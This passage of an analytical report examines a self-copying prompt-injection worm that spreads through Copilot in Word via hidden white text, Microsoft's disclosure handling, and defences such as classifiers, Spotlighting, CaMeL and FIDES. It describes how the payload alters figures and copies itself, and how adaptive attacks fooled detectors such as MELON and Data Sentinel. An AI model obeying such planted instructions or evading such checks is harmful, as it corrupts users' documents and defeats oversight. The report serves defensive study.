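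In a post from the same week, Måløy wrote that "Two mitigation attempts, including a model upgrade, did not close the class". This account and Microsoft's are partly about different things. Microsoft had the exact prompts from Måløy's reports and could check that they no longer worked. CyberInsider reports that the mitigations blocked the original payloads, and that Microsoft had also dealt with the memory and Outlook problems from the first two parts of Måløy's series. If "findings" means those payloads and problems, Microsoft was right. Måløy was writing about all the other payloads that could do the same thing, which Microsoft didn't claim to have stopped.

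Even so, "addressed" overstated the fix. Måløy had offered Microsoft two extra weeks after the test of 15 July to try another mitigation, so the company presumably knew that a version of the attack still worked. A customer who read the statement would probably have concluded that the worm no longer worked. As *Hidden instructions in the document* points out, outsiders have only Måløy's word that reworded payloads worked, and they can't check it while the payload is private. But Microsoft could have disputed the claim in its statement and didn't.

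Microsoft is franker with people who build AI systems than with Copilot's users. *Hidden instructions in the document* quotes Microsoft's guidance for designers, last updated in March 2026, which advises them to "assume indirect prompt injection will happen" and to expect some attacks to succeed. In June, according to The Next Web, Microsoft also wrote that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary". In the document that explains Microsoft 365 Copilot to users, updated on 9 July, Microsoft asks them to review responses and lists indirect attacks among the risks it evaluates. But the section on limitations doesn't mention that a source file might contain instructions to the assistant.

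The advice in Microsoft's July statement has a similar gap. It told customers to install the latest updates, be careful with content from unknown sources and review what the AI produces. Updates could not have been enough, because Måløy's test already included the latest mitigations. After the first hop, the worm arrives in a colleague's report, which few people would consider an unknown source.

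### Publishing before a fix

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw privately and gives it time to fix the problem before telling the public. According to iTnews, the usual period is 90 days. The deadline stops the vendor from postponing a fix forever.

Måløy gave Microsoft longer than the standard 90 days in both cases. The 90 days from the first report ended on 4 June, and two extensions added 54 more. Microsoft had 110 days to deal with the second case. It shipped its second mitigation one day before the postponed deadline.

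Måløy had published the first two parts of the series after Microsoft fixed the problems in them, and wrote of weighing the decision to publish carefully this time. The agreed period had run out, and no robust mitigation for the class was available. Organisations can't reduce their exposure to a risk they don't know about, and the worm spreads through ordinary document work that many of them already do with Copilot. Måløy therefore chose to disclose "at the class level rather than the payload level", describing how the attack works without revealing the prompt.

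Måløy also argued that keeping the problem secret would have provided no additional protection. This is slightly overstated, because secrecy keeps a flaw from attackers who haven't thought of it. But most of what the attack required was already public, and an attacker could have combined a self-copying prompt with hidden text without reading Måløy's post. Cohen and colleagues had described a self-copying prompt in 2024, and *Hidden instructions in the document* mentions that the security company Zenity Labs used tiny white text in a document to attack ChatGPT in August 2025.

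The post did make an attack easier. Anyone who read the coverage learned that the combination works in Word, that the payload has two parts and that Måløy disguised the copying as source tracking. With a Copilot licence, an attacker could try wordings in private until one worked. Måløy needed at most six days to get past the first mitigation and about one day for the second. A newcomer would probably take longer, but these times suggest that withholding the prompt delays a skilled attacker by weeks at most. It does more to hinder people who would have pasted a ready-made payload into a file.

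Withholding the prompt also prevents companies from using it to test their own copies of Word. Måløy could have partly addressed this by giving the prompt privately to a few independent testers and letting them publish whether it worked.

The insurance-standards body ACORD warned users in a helpdesk notice, *Copilot Can See Invisible Ink*, that Copilot can read text they can't see. It advised them to know where their documents came from and to give Copilot's output "a quick read" before sharing it. The notice was better than no warning, but a quick read would miss white text, and probably figures that had all been halved.

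On balance, Måløy's decision to go public seems right. Waiting another month would have been easier to defend if Microsoft had nearly finished a fix for this class of attack, but nothing in its statement suggests that it had.

### A flaw without a number

Security teams track flaws through Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number. An entry typically identifies the product, the severity and the fix, so a company can check whether it has installed the right update. According to *Hidden instructions in the document*, the Word worm apparently had no CVE number as of 3 August.

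The system suits ordinary programming errors. On 10 March 2026, four days after Måløy's first report, Microsoft released its monthly security update, which dealt with more than 80 numbered flaws. Mishcon de Reya's *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026) describes one of them, CVE-2026-26144, which allowed a malicious script in an Excel file to run without a click. Copilot made the consequences worse, but the error was in Excel's code, so programmers could find it, correct it and send the correction to everyone.

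Flaws in Copilot itself can also get CVE numbers. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21521* (2026) covers a flaw in Copilot in Word that could disclose information because Copilot failed to neutralise certain characters with a special meaning. The entry lists a severity of 7.4 out of 10 and an official fix. Prompt injection flaws can get numbers too. Måløy's Outlook findings became CVE-2026-55145, which covers three different attacks.

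The Outlook fix relies on labelling emails from outside the organisation, which ordinary software can recognise. Software can't single out the Word worm's files in the same way, because an infected quarterly report is a genuine internal file.

It is also hard to decide what flaw a CVE entry for the worm should describe. If each payload counts as a separate flaw, Microsoft could fix one after another without making customers much safer, and the list of entries would never end. If the whole class counts as one flaw, the entry might stay open for years and apply equally to other companies' assistants. The affected version is hard to specify too, because Microsoft can change the model on its own servers without the customer installing anything, and the same model may follow a payload one day and ignore it the next. Marking an entry "fixed" is also a poor way to record that an attack now works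 less often.

A catalogue number would still have been useful. The scoring system used for these entries has categories for flaws with only a workaround or no fix, so Microsoft could have listed the worm as an open problem. Companies that follow the catalogue but not the technology press would then have been more likely to hear about it.

### The position in December 2026

Måløy updated the post on 30 July. Smith, who wrote after the update, still reported that Microsoft's mitigations had blocked the original payloads but that modified prompts worked at publication. By early December 2026, more than four months after that last known result, no retest, CVE number, fix for this attack or confirmed attack on a real organisation appears to have become public.

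Copilot has since changed. In November, Microsoft launched a version of Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside Copilot, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*. Måløy had tested Copilot inside Word, so the July result may not apply to the new version. Microsoft may also have strengthened its safeguards without announcing it, which would fit its description of continuous work on them. Microsoft could clear up much of the uncertainty by running Måløy's old prompts, and some new ones, on the current product and publishing how often they succeed.

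People outside the laboratory do plant instructions for AI assistants when they have something to gain. Microsoft has observed many attempts at what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, in which a link fills in a prompt that tells the assistant to remember a recommendation. These attacks don't copy themselves, and they are much easier to spot than a document worm would be. Microsoft found them partly by analysing the public web, whereas an infected quarterly report would normally sit in a company's private folders.

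## Why is prompt injection still unsolved?

Microsoft could block each of Måløy's payloads, but not the whole class of attack, because the weakness is in how a language model receives text.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a model processes the context, software splits the text into tokens, such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each one with a number. The model receives these numbers as a single row and calculates which token is likely to come next. It adds a token to the row and repeats the calculation until the response is complete. In Måløy's example, the employee's request, the company's accounts and the attacker's payload are all parts of the same row.

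The software also inserts special tokens that mark, for example, where the user's turn begins. But these markers are only more numbers in the model's input. The model learned in training to follow the text after some markers more readily than the text after others, and no part of the system enforces this tendency. A payload can still get the model to follow it by looking like part of the task, as Måløy's did.

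Kirschenbaum's *In the AI Era, Language is Now an Attack Surface* (2026) compares the problem to that of the telephone network of about 1970, which carried voices and routing commands on the same lines. John Draper found that a plastic whistle from a cereal box produced a 2,600-hertz tone that the network treated as a command, and he used it to make free calls. Phone companies eventually fixed this by sending the commands over a separate channel.

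Databases got a similar fix for SQL injection, called the parameterised query. The programmer writes the command in advance and leaves a gap for the name that a visitor will type:

```
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = ?
```

The database interprets this command before it receives the name, then only compares the name with those in the table. If a visitor types a database command instead, the database searches for an employee with that text as a name and finds no match.

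In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 analysis from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads security specialists to expect a similar fix. A database processes commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce that distinction. Inside a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

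A document assistant also has to do more with a source file than a database does with a name, because the file has to influence the new document. Users may even want the assistant to follow instructions in the file, such as the rules in a style guide. Whether the assistant should obey a sentence depends on what the user wanted, which it can't determine from a marker around the file.

David C suggests treating the problem as a case of the "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. In Word, Copilot can edit the quarterly report that the attacker can't. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", since they have no reliable way to make that check.

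### Ways to teach a model the difference

Developers have tried to make models better at identifying which text to obey. One method ranks instructions by source, with the vendor's standing instructions first, the user's request second, and the contents of files and web pages last. The developer trains the model on conflicts between these sources and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one.

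According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on this ranking and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks thus succeeded 2.87% of the time, hundreds of times as often as direct ones. For Word users, only the indirect figure matters, because the payload arrives in a source file. Much of the gap may exist because an assistant can refuse a suspicious user but has to keep using a suspicious file.

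Another method is to mark the untrusted text. Microsoft researchers developed a version called Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate that text from the user's request and tells the model what the markers mean. Prompt Sandwiching instead repeats the request after the untrusted text to keep the model on the user's task. Both are easy to add because the developer only has to change the context, not the model. David C recommends marking as a way to make attacks harder, but not to stop them.

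Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks, which researchers call adversarial training. StruQ and MetaSecAlign do this for prompt injection. Developers hope that a model trained on enough attacks will also resist new ones.

Finally, a developer can leave the model unchanged and add a separate classifier, usually a much smaller model, that labels the model's input or output as safe or unsafe. PromptGuard, which did badly in the *CrackedPDFs* test, is one of these classifiers.

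### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most of these defences stopped nearly all attacks when their developers tested them. But the developers usually ran a fixed list of known attacks, or general attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested twelve defences against attackers who knew which defence they faced.

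Their automated attacks all followed the same cycle:

1. Propose several attack texts.
2. Try them against the defended model and score the results.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Use the scores to propose better texts, and start again.

In the search version, a language model rewrote the best attacks so far. In the reinforcement-learning version, the model that wrote the attacks also learned from the scores. A third version used the target model's internal calculations, which needs much more access and proved less reliable. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

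The table gives the results of the automated attacks. RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the others are defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording found by an optimisation program | 98% |
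| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| Protect AI Detector | Classifier | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's classifier | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Over 80% |
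| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

By contrast, the fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

MELON, a defence against prompt injection, shows how an attacker can adapt. It runs the assistant once with the user's request and once with a request to summarise the material. If the assistant takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, the instruction to do so probably came from the material. Once the attack program had a description of this method, it soon found texts that told the model not to take the harmful action if the task was a summary. The action then didn't appear in the second run, so MELON raised no alarm.

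Classifiers failed because many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously hostile. One looked like a note about company policy on rescheduling meetings, and a classifier that flagged such notes would also flag a lot of ordinary office text. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful against unsophisticated attackers, which seems fair, since most of the injections found on real web pages were crude.

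These results do not mean that 95% of real attacks would get past Spotlighting, because the team gave itself plenty of computing power and, in the tests of classifiers, let the attack program see how confident the classifier was. The team was testing whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much work this would take. Someone who attacks Copilot sees only the finished document and has to run each test through Word. But Måløy did more or less the same thing by hand to get past Microsoft's first mitigation. On a selection of the tests, human competitors also did better than the search program, which succeeded 69% of the time, while the competitors, taken together, succeeded every time.

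*The Attacker Moves Second* does not rule out training models against attacks that improve along with them. Work on image recognition had shown that this makes models more robust, while training on a fixed set of attacks teaches them little. OpenAI has since applied a similar idea to language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI attacker that the company trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses the attacker to find weaknesses and make new models more robust. It also writes that its latest models had already "saturated" the commonly used tests, meaning that they scored too high for the tests to remain informative. Given the findings of *The Attacker Moves Second*, these scores may reflect weak tests as much as robust models.

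### Must a model read an attack to recognise it?

Måløy thinks that no amount of checking by models can solve the problem, because a model has to read the attacker's text to judge whether it is an attack, and by then the text is already affecting the judgement. Måløy compares this to running an untrusted program to find out whether it is safe. If a second model checks the text first, it has to read the text too, so a third would have to protect the second, and the result, as The Next Web quotes Måløy, is "LLMs all the way down". According to iTnews, Måløy also argues that a detector able to recognise such sophisticated attacks has to be roughly as capable as the model it protects.

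A checker that is itself a language model can't guarantee that it will catch every injection, because some text may exist that makes it give the wrong answer, and nobody can try every possible text. Attacks on Data Sentinel show this. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat and tells it to ignore the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably hijacked it. The successful attacks didn't stop the model from repeating the word, but they redefined the assistant's task so that it did the wrong thing.

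But a model that reads a payload may ignore it, whereas a computer that runs a malicious program carries out its instructions. People also have to read a fraudulent email before they can recognise it, and most of them aren't defrauded. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) makes a similar comparison with fast-food workers, who refuse when a customer tells them to hand over the cash drawer. They rely on instinct, on what they have learned from other people and on job training. Current models are much worse at this, but the comparison shows that a reader can take in an instruction without having to obey it.

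A second model also adds some protection, even though it can be fooled too, because it has a different job. If a classifier can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", a payload that fools it gets no further than the assistant's context. The same text must then make the assistant halve the figures. Nasr and colleagues found texts that did both, but such texts are rarer than those that do only one.

Suppose 10% of payloads work on the assistant and 10% get past the classifier. If the two failures are independent, only 1% of payloads do both, but if the same payloads do both, the classifier adds no protection. Real systems fall somewhere in between, and Måløy's argument can't establish where, because the overlap has to be measured. Two models from the same company, trained on much the same text, would probably share more weaknesses than two unrelated ones.

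The claim about capability is partly right. The small classifiers missed attacks that read like ordinary company policy, and a checker would need a good understanding of the user's task to flag them. Hidden text is different, because a fairly simple program such as PhantomLint can detect that a paragraph is missing from the page without understanding what the paragraph says. Such a program would catch the white text in Måløy's worm, but not a visible payload.

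Måløy's argument also applies only to checks done by models. It doesn't show that a defense must fail if it uses ordinary software to limit what the assistant may do, regardless of what the model decides.

### How often attacks succeeded in 2026

AI companies now publish some injection rates in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany new models. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 covers attacks on an assistant that operates a web browser. VentureBeat compared the results with and without Anthropic's extra safeguards around the model. Digital Applied (2026) took coding figures from the June card for Claude Fable 5, which used attacks that adapted to the model, with 200 attempts at each scenario.

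OpenAI revised its figures for GPT-5.6 on 3 August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Sol was the most vulnerable of the three GPT-5.6 models in the indirect tests, at 3.77%, and Luna was the least, at 2.94%. Sol failed on only about 0.05% of the direct attacks that GPT-Red generated.

The best independent comparison is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which includes models from autumn 2026. The security company planted attacks in professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and based them on attacks it had seen in practice. The attacker's goals included stealing data and installing ransomware.

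| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, no extra safeguards | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
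| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Professional tasks | 33.3% | PromptArmor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Professional tasks | 10.0% | PromptArmor |
| GPT-6 Astra | Professional tasks | 7.6% | PromptArmor |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Professional tasks | 2.4% | PromptArmor |

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of almost nine. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and set out to find ones that work on the best models, while OpenAI was testing its own product. A model has no single true attack success rate, because the rate depends on which attacks are used and can rise as soon as someone thinks of a better attack.

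The downward trend in failure rates is clearer than the exact rates. In the browser tests without safeguards, the rate fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, and to 5.9% for Mythos Preview, a stronger model not on general sale. On FrontierBreach, Grok 4.5 failed 91.4% of the time and Grok 4.7 failed 33.3%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an outside test of indirect injection. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

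However, newer models are not always safer. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed half of PromptArmor's tests, while the older Kimi K3 failed less than a third, a difference too large to be due to chance.

More reasoning does not always help either. With safeguards on, attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser succeeded 0.5% of the time when the model reasoned at length before acting, but did not succeed in any of the 129 test environments when it didn't.

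None of these tests used a payload that copies itself into a Word report. Måløy's last retest used the GPT-5.6 model family, so a rate between 4% and 33% is the nearest thing to an estimate for Copilot at the time. It is a poor estimate because Copilot has its own standing instructions and filters, and Måløy had tuned the payload to the product.

### Why a low rate may not be low enough

A success rate of 0.5% per attempt sounds safe, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 200 attempts at 0.5%, this gives:

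> 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

At a success rate of about 0.5% per attempt, the rate for Opus 4.8 with its safeguards, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.05% per attempt, the chance would be about 10%. Keeping it below 1% would require a rate of about 0.005%, a hundredth of the current one. Two hundred attempts is not many for an attacker who can send files to every employee of a large company, or who has a Copilot licence and can spend an afternoon on the attempts.

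Repeated attempts are rarely independent. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results for repeated attacks on an assistant that operates a computer's graphical interface. Without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached about 79% after eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

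Attack success rates vary widely between situations. In some, an attack works almost at once, and in others it fails however often the attacker tries. An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that every attempt has a 0.5% chance, in which case at least one of 200 attempts would succeed 63% of the time. It could also mean that the attack always works in one situation out of 200 and never in the rest, in which case repeated attempts would leave the chance at 0.5%. If the attacker repeats the attempt without learning from failures, the true figure lies between these two, so 63% is an upper limit. Attackers who learn from their failures can exceed it, as the programs in *The Attacker Moves Second* did.

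Low injection success rates should limit a worm much more than they limit file theft, because a worm has to succeed again at every hop and a thief needs to succeed only once. In the earlier example of an infected report, R was 0.8 when the model followed the payload's instructions half the time. If it followed them 0.5% of the time, R would be 0.008, and nearly every chain would end with the first document. Even the popular template would have an R of only 0.12.

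But this calculation uses the average over all payloads, and an attacker would release only the best one. Suppose one payload in 200 always works and the others never do, so the average is still 0.5%. An attacker who privately tries 200 payloads, picked at random, has a 63% chance of finding one that works. For that payload, R in the same office is 1.6, twice the original figure, and the worm can spread. The example is extreme, but a payload that works for one employee may well work for colleagues who use the same model. To let readers judge the danger of a worm, a vendor would have to publish how reliably the best known payload works when many people use the same file, because the usual average doesn't show this.

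### Whether falling rates are enough

People who expect prompt injection to persist mostly mean that nobody can rule it out. Schneier on Security argues that vendors can block particular techniques but that general protection is impossible with today's language models. David C advises companies to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) called it unsurprising that, after 144 days, there was still no mitigation for the whole class of attack behind the Word worm.

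Microsoft's position, as in its guidance for designers, is similar. Writing about attempts to plant recommendations in assistants' memories, Microsoft reported that several earlier attacks on Copilot no longer worked and that its protections "continue to evolve as new techniques are identified", which suggests a contest with attackers that has no set end.

OpenAI is more hopeful in its account of GPT-Red. It sees the shortage of good attacks to train on as the bottleneck and an automated attacker as a way to remove it, so that safety can improve along with the models' abilities. The results so far give this view some support. In 2025, adaptive attacks broke all twelve defences. A year later, PromptArmor's realistic attacks on the leading models succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon only 2.4% of the time (±2.2 points). But FrontierBreach is a benchmark for comparing many models, and an attacker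 who spent a week on Gemini alone might do much better.

These positions are partly compatible, because a problem can have no complete solution and still become rare, as email fraud has in companies with good filters. The remaining disagreement is over whether the low rates will last against people with a strong reason to find the exceptions, and no public test of 2026 settles it. For now, the falling rates are a good reason to use a newer model, but not to let it write financial reports that nobody checks. David C says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model.

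David C also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases. Safer defaults made these attacks rare only after a decade of break-ins.

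## What can stop a document worm from spreading?

A worm is in one respect easier to stop than a single prompt injection. Each hop depends on several conditions, so a defence only has to break one of them, and it doesn't have to work every time. In the earlier example of a popular template with an R of 12, the worm would die out if a defence stopped more than 11 in 12 hops.

An attacker would release the payload that works best, so defences that don't depend on the payload's wording are more useful than their average success rates suggest.

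### Keeping untrusted files out of the context

Måøy advises customers to treat every document from outside the organisation as untrusted when they use it with Copilot. Smith recommends finding out who supplied a file and why before attaching it, storing approved sources separately from incoming files, and avoiding broad requests that let Copilot choose the sources for an important report. Administrators can also exclude a SharePoint site from Copilot's index, which would suit a site where staff save downloads.

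These habits would probably not have protected the employee in Måløy's example, who had good reason to trust the source of the market analysis. They make a first infection less likely but do little to contain one, because the worm then spreads through colleagues' reports.

Cohen and colleagues consider a stricter rule under which an email assistant would store only messages from approved senders, or only those that the user wrote or answered. They note that the assistant would then have less material to draw on. A company could similarly restrict Copilot to a list of approved documents, but that list would surely include last quarter's report. This would help against a worm only if somebody checked each file's text before approving it, which is feasible for twenty standard sources but not for a whole shared library.

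The most drastic defense is to turn Copilot off with a checkbox in Word's options. Malwarebytes also lists milder settings, such as hiding the chat pane, but says these don't stop the attack.

### Passing on only visible text

The software that extracts a file's text could leave out everything a reader can't see. It has the colour and size of each run of text until it discards the formatting, so it could remove white text first. This would have kept Måløy's payload from reaching the model, however it was worded.

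If a filter for hidden text removed a harmless passage by mistake, it would usually do little harm, because the assistant would still have all the text the user can see. A searchable scan, however, keeps all its text in an invisible layer, so the filter would have to read the text from the picture instead. Users may also want Copilot to read comments and image descriptions. The filter would also have to check the background colour, because white headings on a dark table row are legible.

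Comparing the extracted text with an image of the page, as PhantomLint does, would catch text hidden in more ways but take longer. Neither approach stops a visible payload. Microsoft has not announced such a filter for Word.

### Limiting what a source file can influence

Data-flow control limits the consequences if a model follows a planted instruction. Ordinary software tracks which data came from untrusted sources and enforces rules about what that data may affect. The two best-known systems are CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, and Microsoft's FIDES.

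Both build on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which the model that plans and acts never reads untrusted text. A second model reads it but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example that shows how CaMeL uses this design. A user wants the assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat and send Bob a note about a meeting:

1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python: read the chat, extract the address, send the note.
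2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan line by line.
3. The interpreter gives the chat to the second model, which returns an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches a tag to the address that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each action, a rule that somebody wrote in advance checks the tags and allows or blocks the action.

An instruction in the chat to delete the user's files has no effect, because the plan already exists and the second model can't delete anything. But the chat could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and Willison's design alone does not prevent this. In CaMeL, a rule at step 5 can block messages to an address that came from untrusted text.

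*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which lets the model choose each step as it goes. Each piece of data has a label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality. Anything that draws on both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have a second model answer a question about it. If the only possible answers are yes and no, an injection can make the answer wrong but can't use it to pass on further instructions.

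Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an unprotected assistant carried out injected tasks 152 times. With FIDES and its rules switched on, the assistant carried out none. The researchers used only one standard attack, but this weakens the evidence less than it would for a classifier, because the rules depend on where data came from and not on its wording.

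The protection was expensive. The table shows the share of user tasks that each version completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Unprotected assistant | Same assistant with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

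FIDES's task completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected assistant's. Costa and colleagues emphasise that it completes 8% more tasks than a basic assistant, but that assistant works under the same rules as FIDES. Better models reduce this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and models have improved a great deal since then.

Some of the loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. An office worker who tells Copilot to follow a style guide from outside the company is asking it to do the same thing.

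### Data-flow control in a drafting task

Nobody has published a test of these systems on a document worm, so what follows is an inference from how they work. Suppose Word used data-flow control when the employee drafted the quarterly report:

1. The software labels the request and the company's accounts as trusted, and the market analysis as untrusted.
2. The main model, which has not seen the market analysis, plans the report. The financial section will use the accounts, and the market section will contain a summary of the analysis.
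3. A second model reads the market analysis, including the payload, and returns a summary.
4. The software puts the summary in the market section. A rule prevents untrusted text from affecting the financial section.

The second model might follow the payload, but it has no access to the accounts and can't edit the financial section, so the revenue figure would stay at $48 million. If the main model's plan sets the formatting, the second model couldn't make its text white either.

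The market section is harder to protect, since a useful report has to contain text derived from its sources. The payload could still make the summary false, or make the second model copy the payload into it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and give the example of an email that makes the second model return an empty summary. They apply their rules to actions such as sending a message, and treat text shown to the user as harmless. When they checked AgentDojo's scoring by hand, they did not count attacks that only changed some text as successes, but an attack in Word works entirely by changing text.

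Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says developers can do without FIDES if "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action". A wrong answer from a drafting assistant may contain instructions, which become part of the input when a colleague drafts the next report from that answer. The assistant may therefore need FIDES even though it seems to fit Microsoft's description.

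Stopping the second hop would require the labels to stay with the saved file. FIDES can use a label that lists everyone who might have influenced a piece of data, and a document made from several sources inherits all their lists:

> writers(quarterly report) = writers(accounts) ∪ writers(market analysis)

The attacker could have written part of the market analysis, and so part of the quarterly report and any board report based on it. Word would need to label each passage, because with a single label for the whole file, one outside source would make every figure in the report untrusted. Word would also need to keep the labels when people copy text or send the file to a partner.

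If Word instead treated every internal file as trusted, it would accept the infected quarterly report as a safe source. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar choice in a Microsoft and GitHub prototype for code, which labels files from public repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted. This labeling is a reasonable defense against an outsider who posts a malicious comment, but a worm's copies come from insiders.

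A company can get part of the benefit now if Copilot writes the prose and a person inserts the financial tables directly from the accounts. Someone would still need to check any figures in the prose.

### From research systems to office products

CaMeL checks each action against its rules only when the action is about to happen, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore built CaMeLoT, which checks the whole plan against the rules before anything runs and asks the model to repair the plan if it fails the check. The check must account for every path the plan might take through a loop, so it can reject some safe plans.

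CaMeL's use of Python is also a problem, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), because features such as dynamic typing make it hard to analyse a plan in advance and give strong guarantees about where data can go.

*SPA* (2026) extends data-flow control to agents that retain information between requests. This is closer to the problem in Word, where a saved report carries the payload into later requests. *Flowsh* (2026) applies the idea to a shell, the program an agent uses to run commands on a computer.

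Microsoft released FIDES for developers on 20 May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework. Microsoft warns that FIDES treats a data source as trusted if the developer forgets to label it. Once the main model has read untrusted text, FIDES normally treats the rest of the task as untrusted, which can block harmless actions. Developers can avoid this by hiding the text from the main model, but that requires extra calls to a second model.

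There is also experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, and in a gateway for some Work IQ tools. In the Work IQ example, which is about leaks, an assistant reads one email that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see. Only Alex may see a text based on both, so the software won't send that text to Marco without asking. This rule would not stop the Word worm, which passes between colleagues who are all allowed to read the report. Microsoft's descriptions of these prototypes don't mention Copilot in Word.

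### Checking the new document before it is saved

A worm has to reproduce itself, so its text appears both in a source and in the new document. Ordinary injections need not leave this trace. Cohen and colleagues used it to build a detector for Morris II, their email worm, and named it the Virtual Donkey after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. It runs after the model has drafted an email:

1. The software compares the draft with each email in the context.
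2. It calculates three standard measures of overlap. BLEU counts short sequences of words that match exactly, METEOR also accepts near matches, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words in the same order.
3. It keeps the highest value of each measure.
4. A small classifier uses these values to decide whether the draft contains a worm. If so, the software warns the user, who decides whether to send the email.

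The researchers trained and tested the detector on 10,000 emails, half of which contained the worm. They set the alarm threshold so that the detector caught every worm in the test, a true positive rate of 1.0. The false positive rate was then 0.015, or about one false alarm for every 66 harmless emails. At the default threshold, the detector also caught every worm but raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

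Even a false-alarm rate of one in 66 is high if worms are rare. If one draft in 10,000 contained a worm, users would see about 150 false alarms for each real one, and many would learn to click past the warning.

The detector also recognised worms with different harmful tasks and jailbreaks, but it was less accurate on unfamiliar mail. Cohen and colleagues measured how well it separated infected drafts from harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored at least 0.99 on new harmful tasks, but between 0.79 and 0.97 on a collection of Hillary Clinton's emails, depending on which measures of overlap it used. An organisation would therefore probably have to adjust the detector to its own documents.

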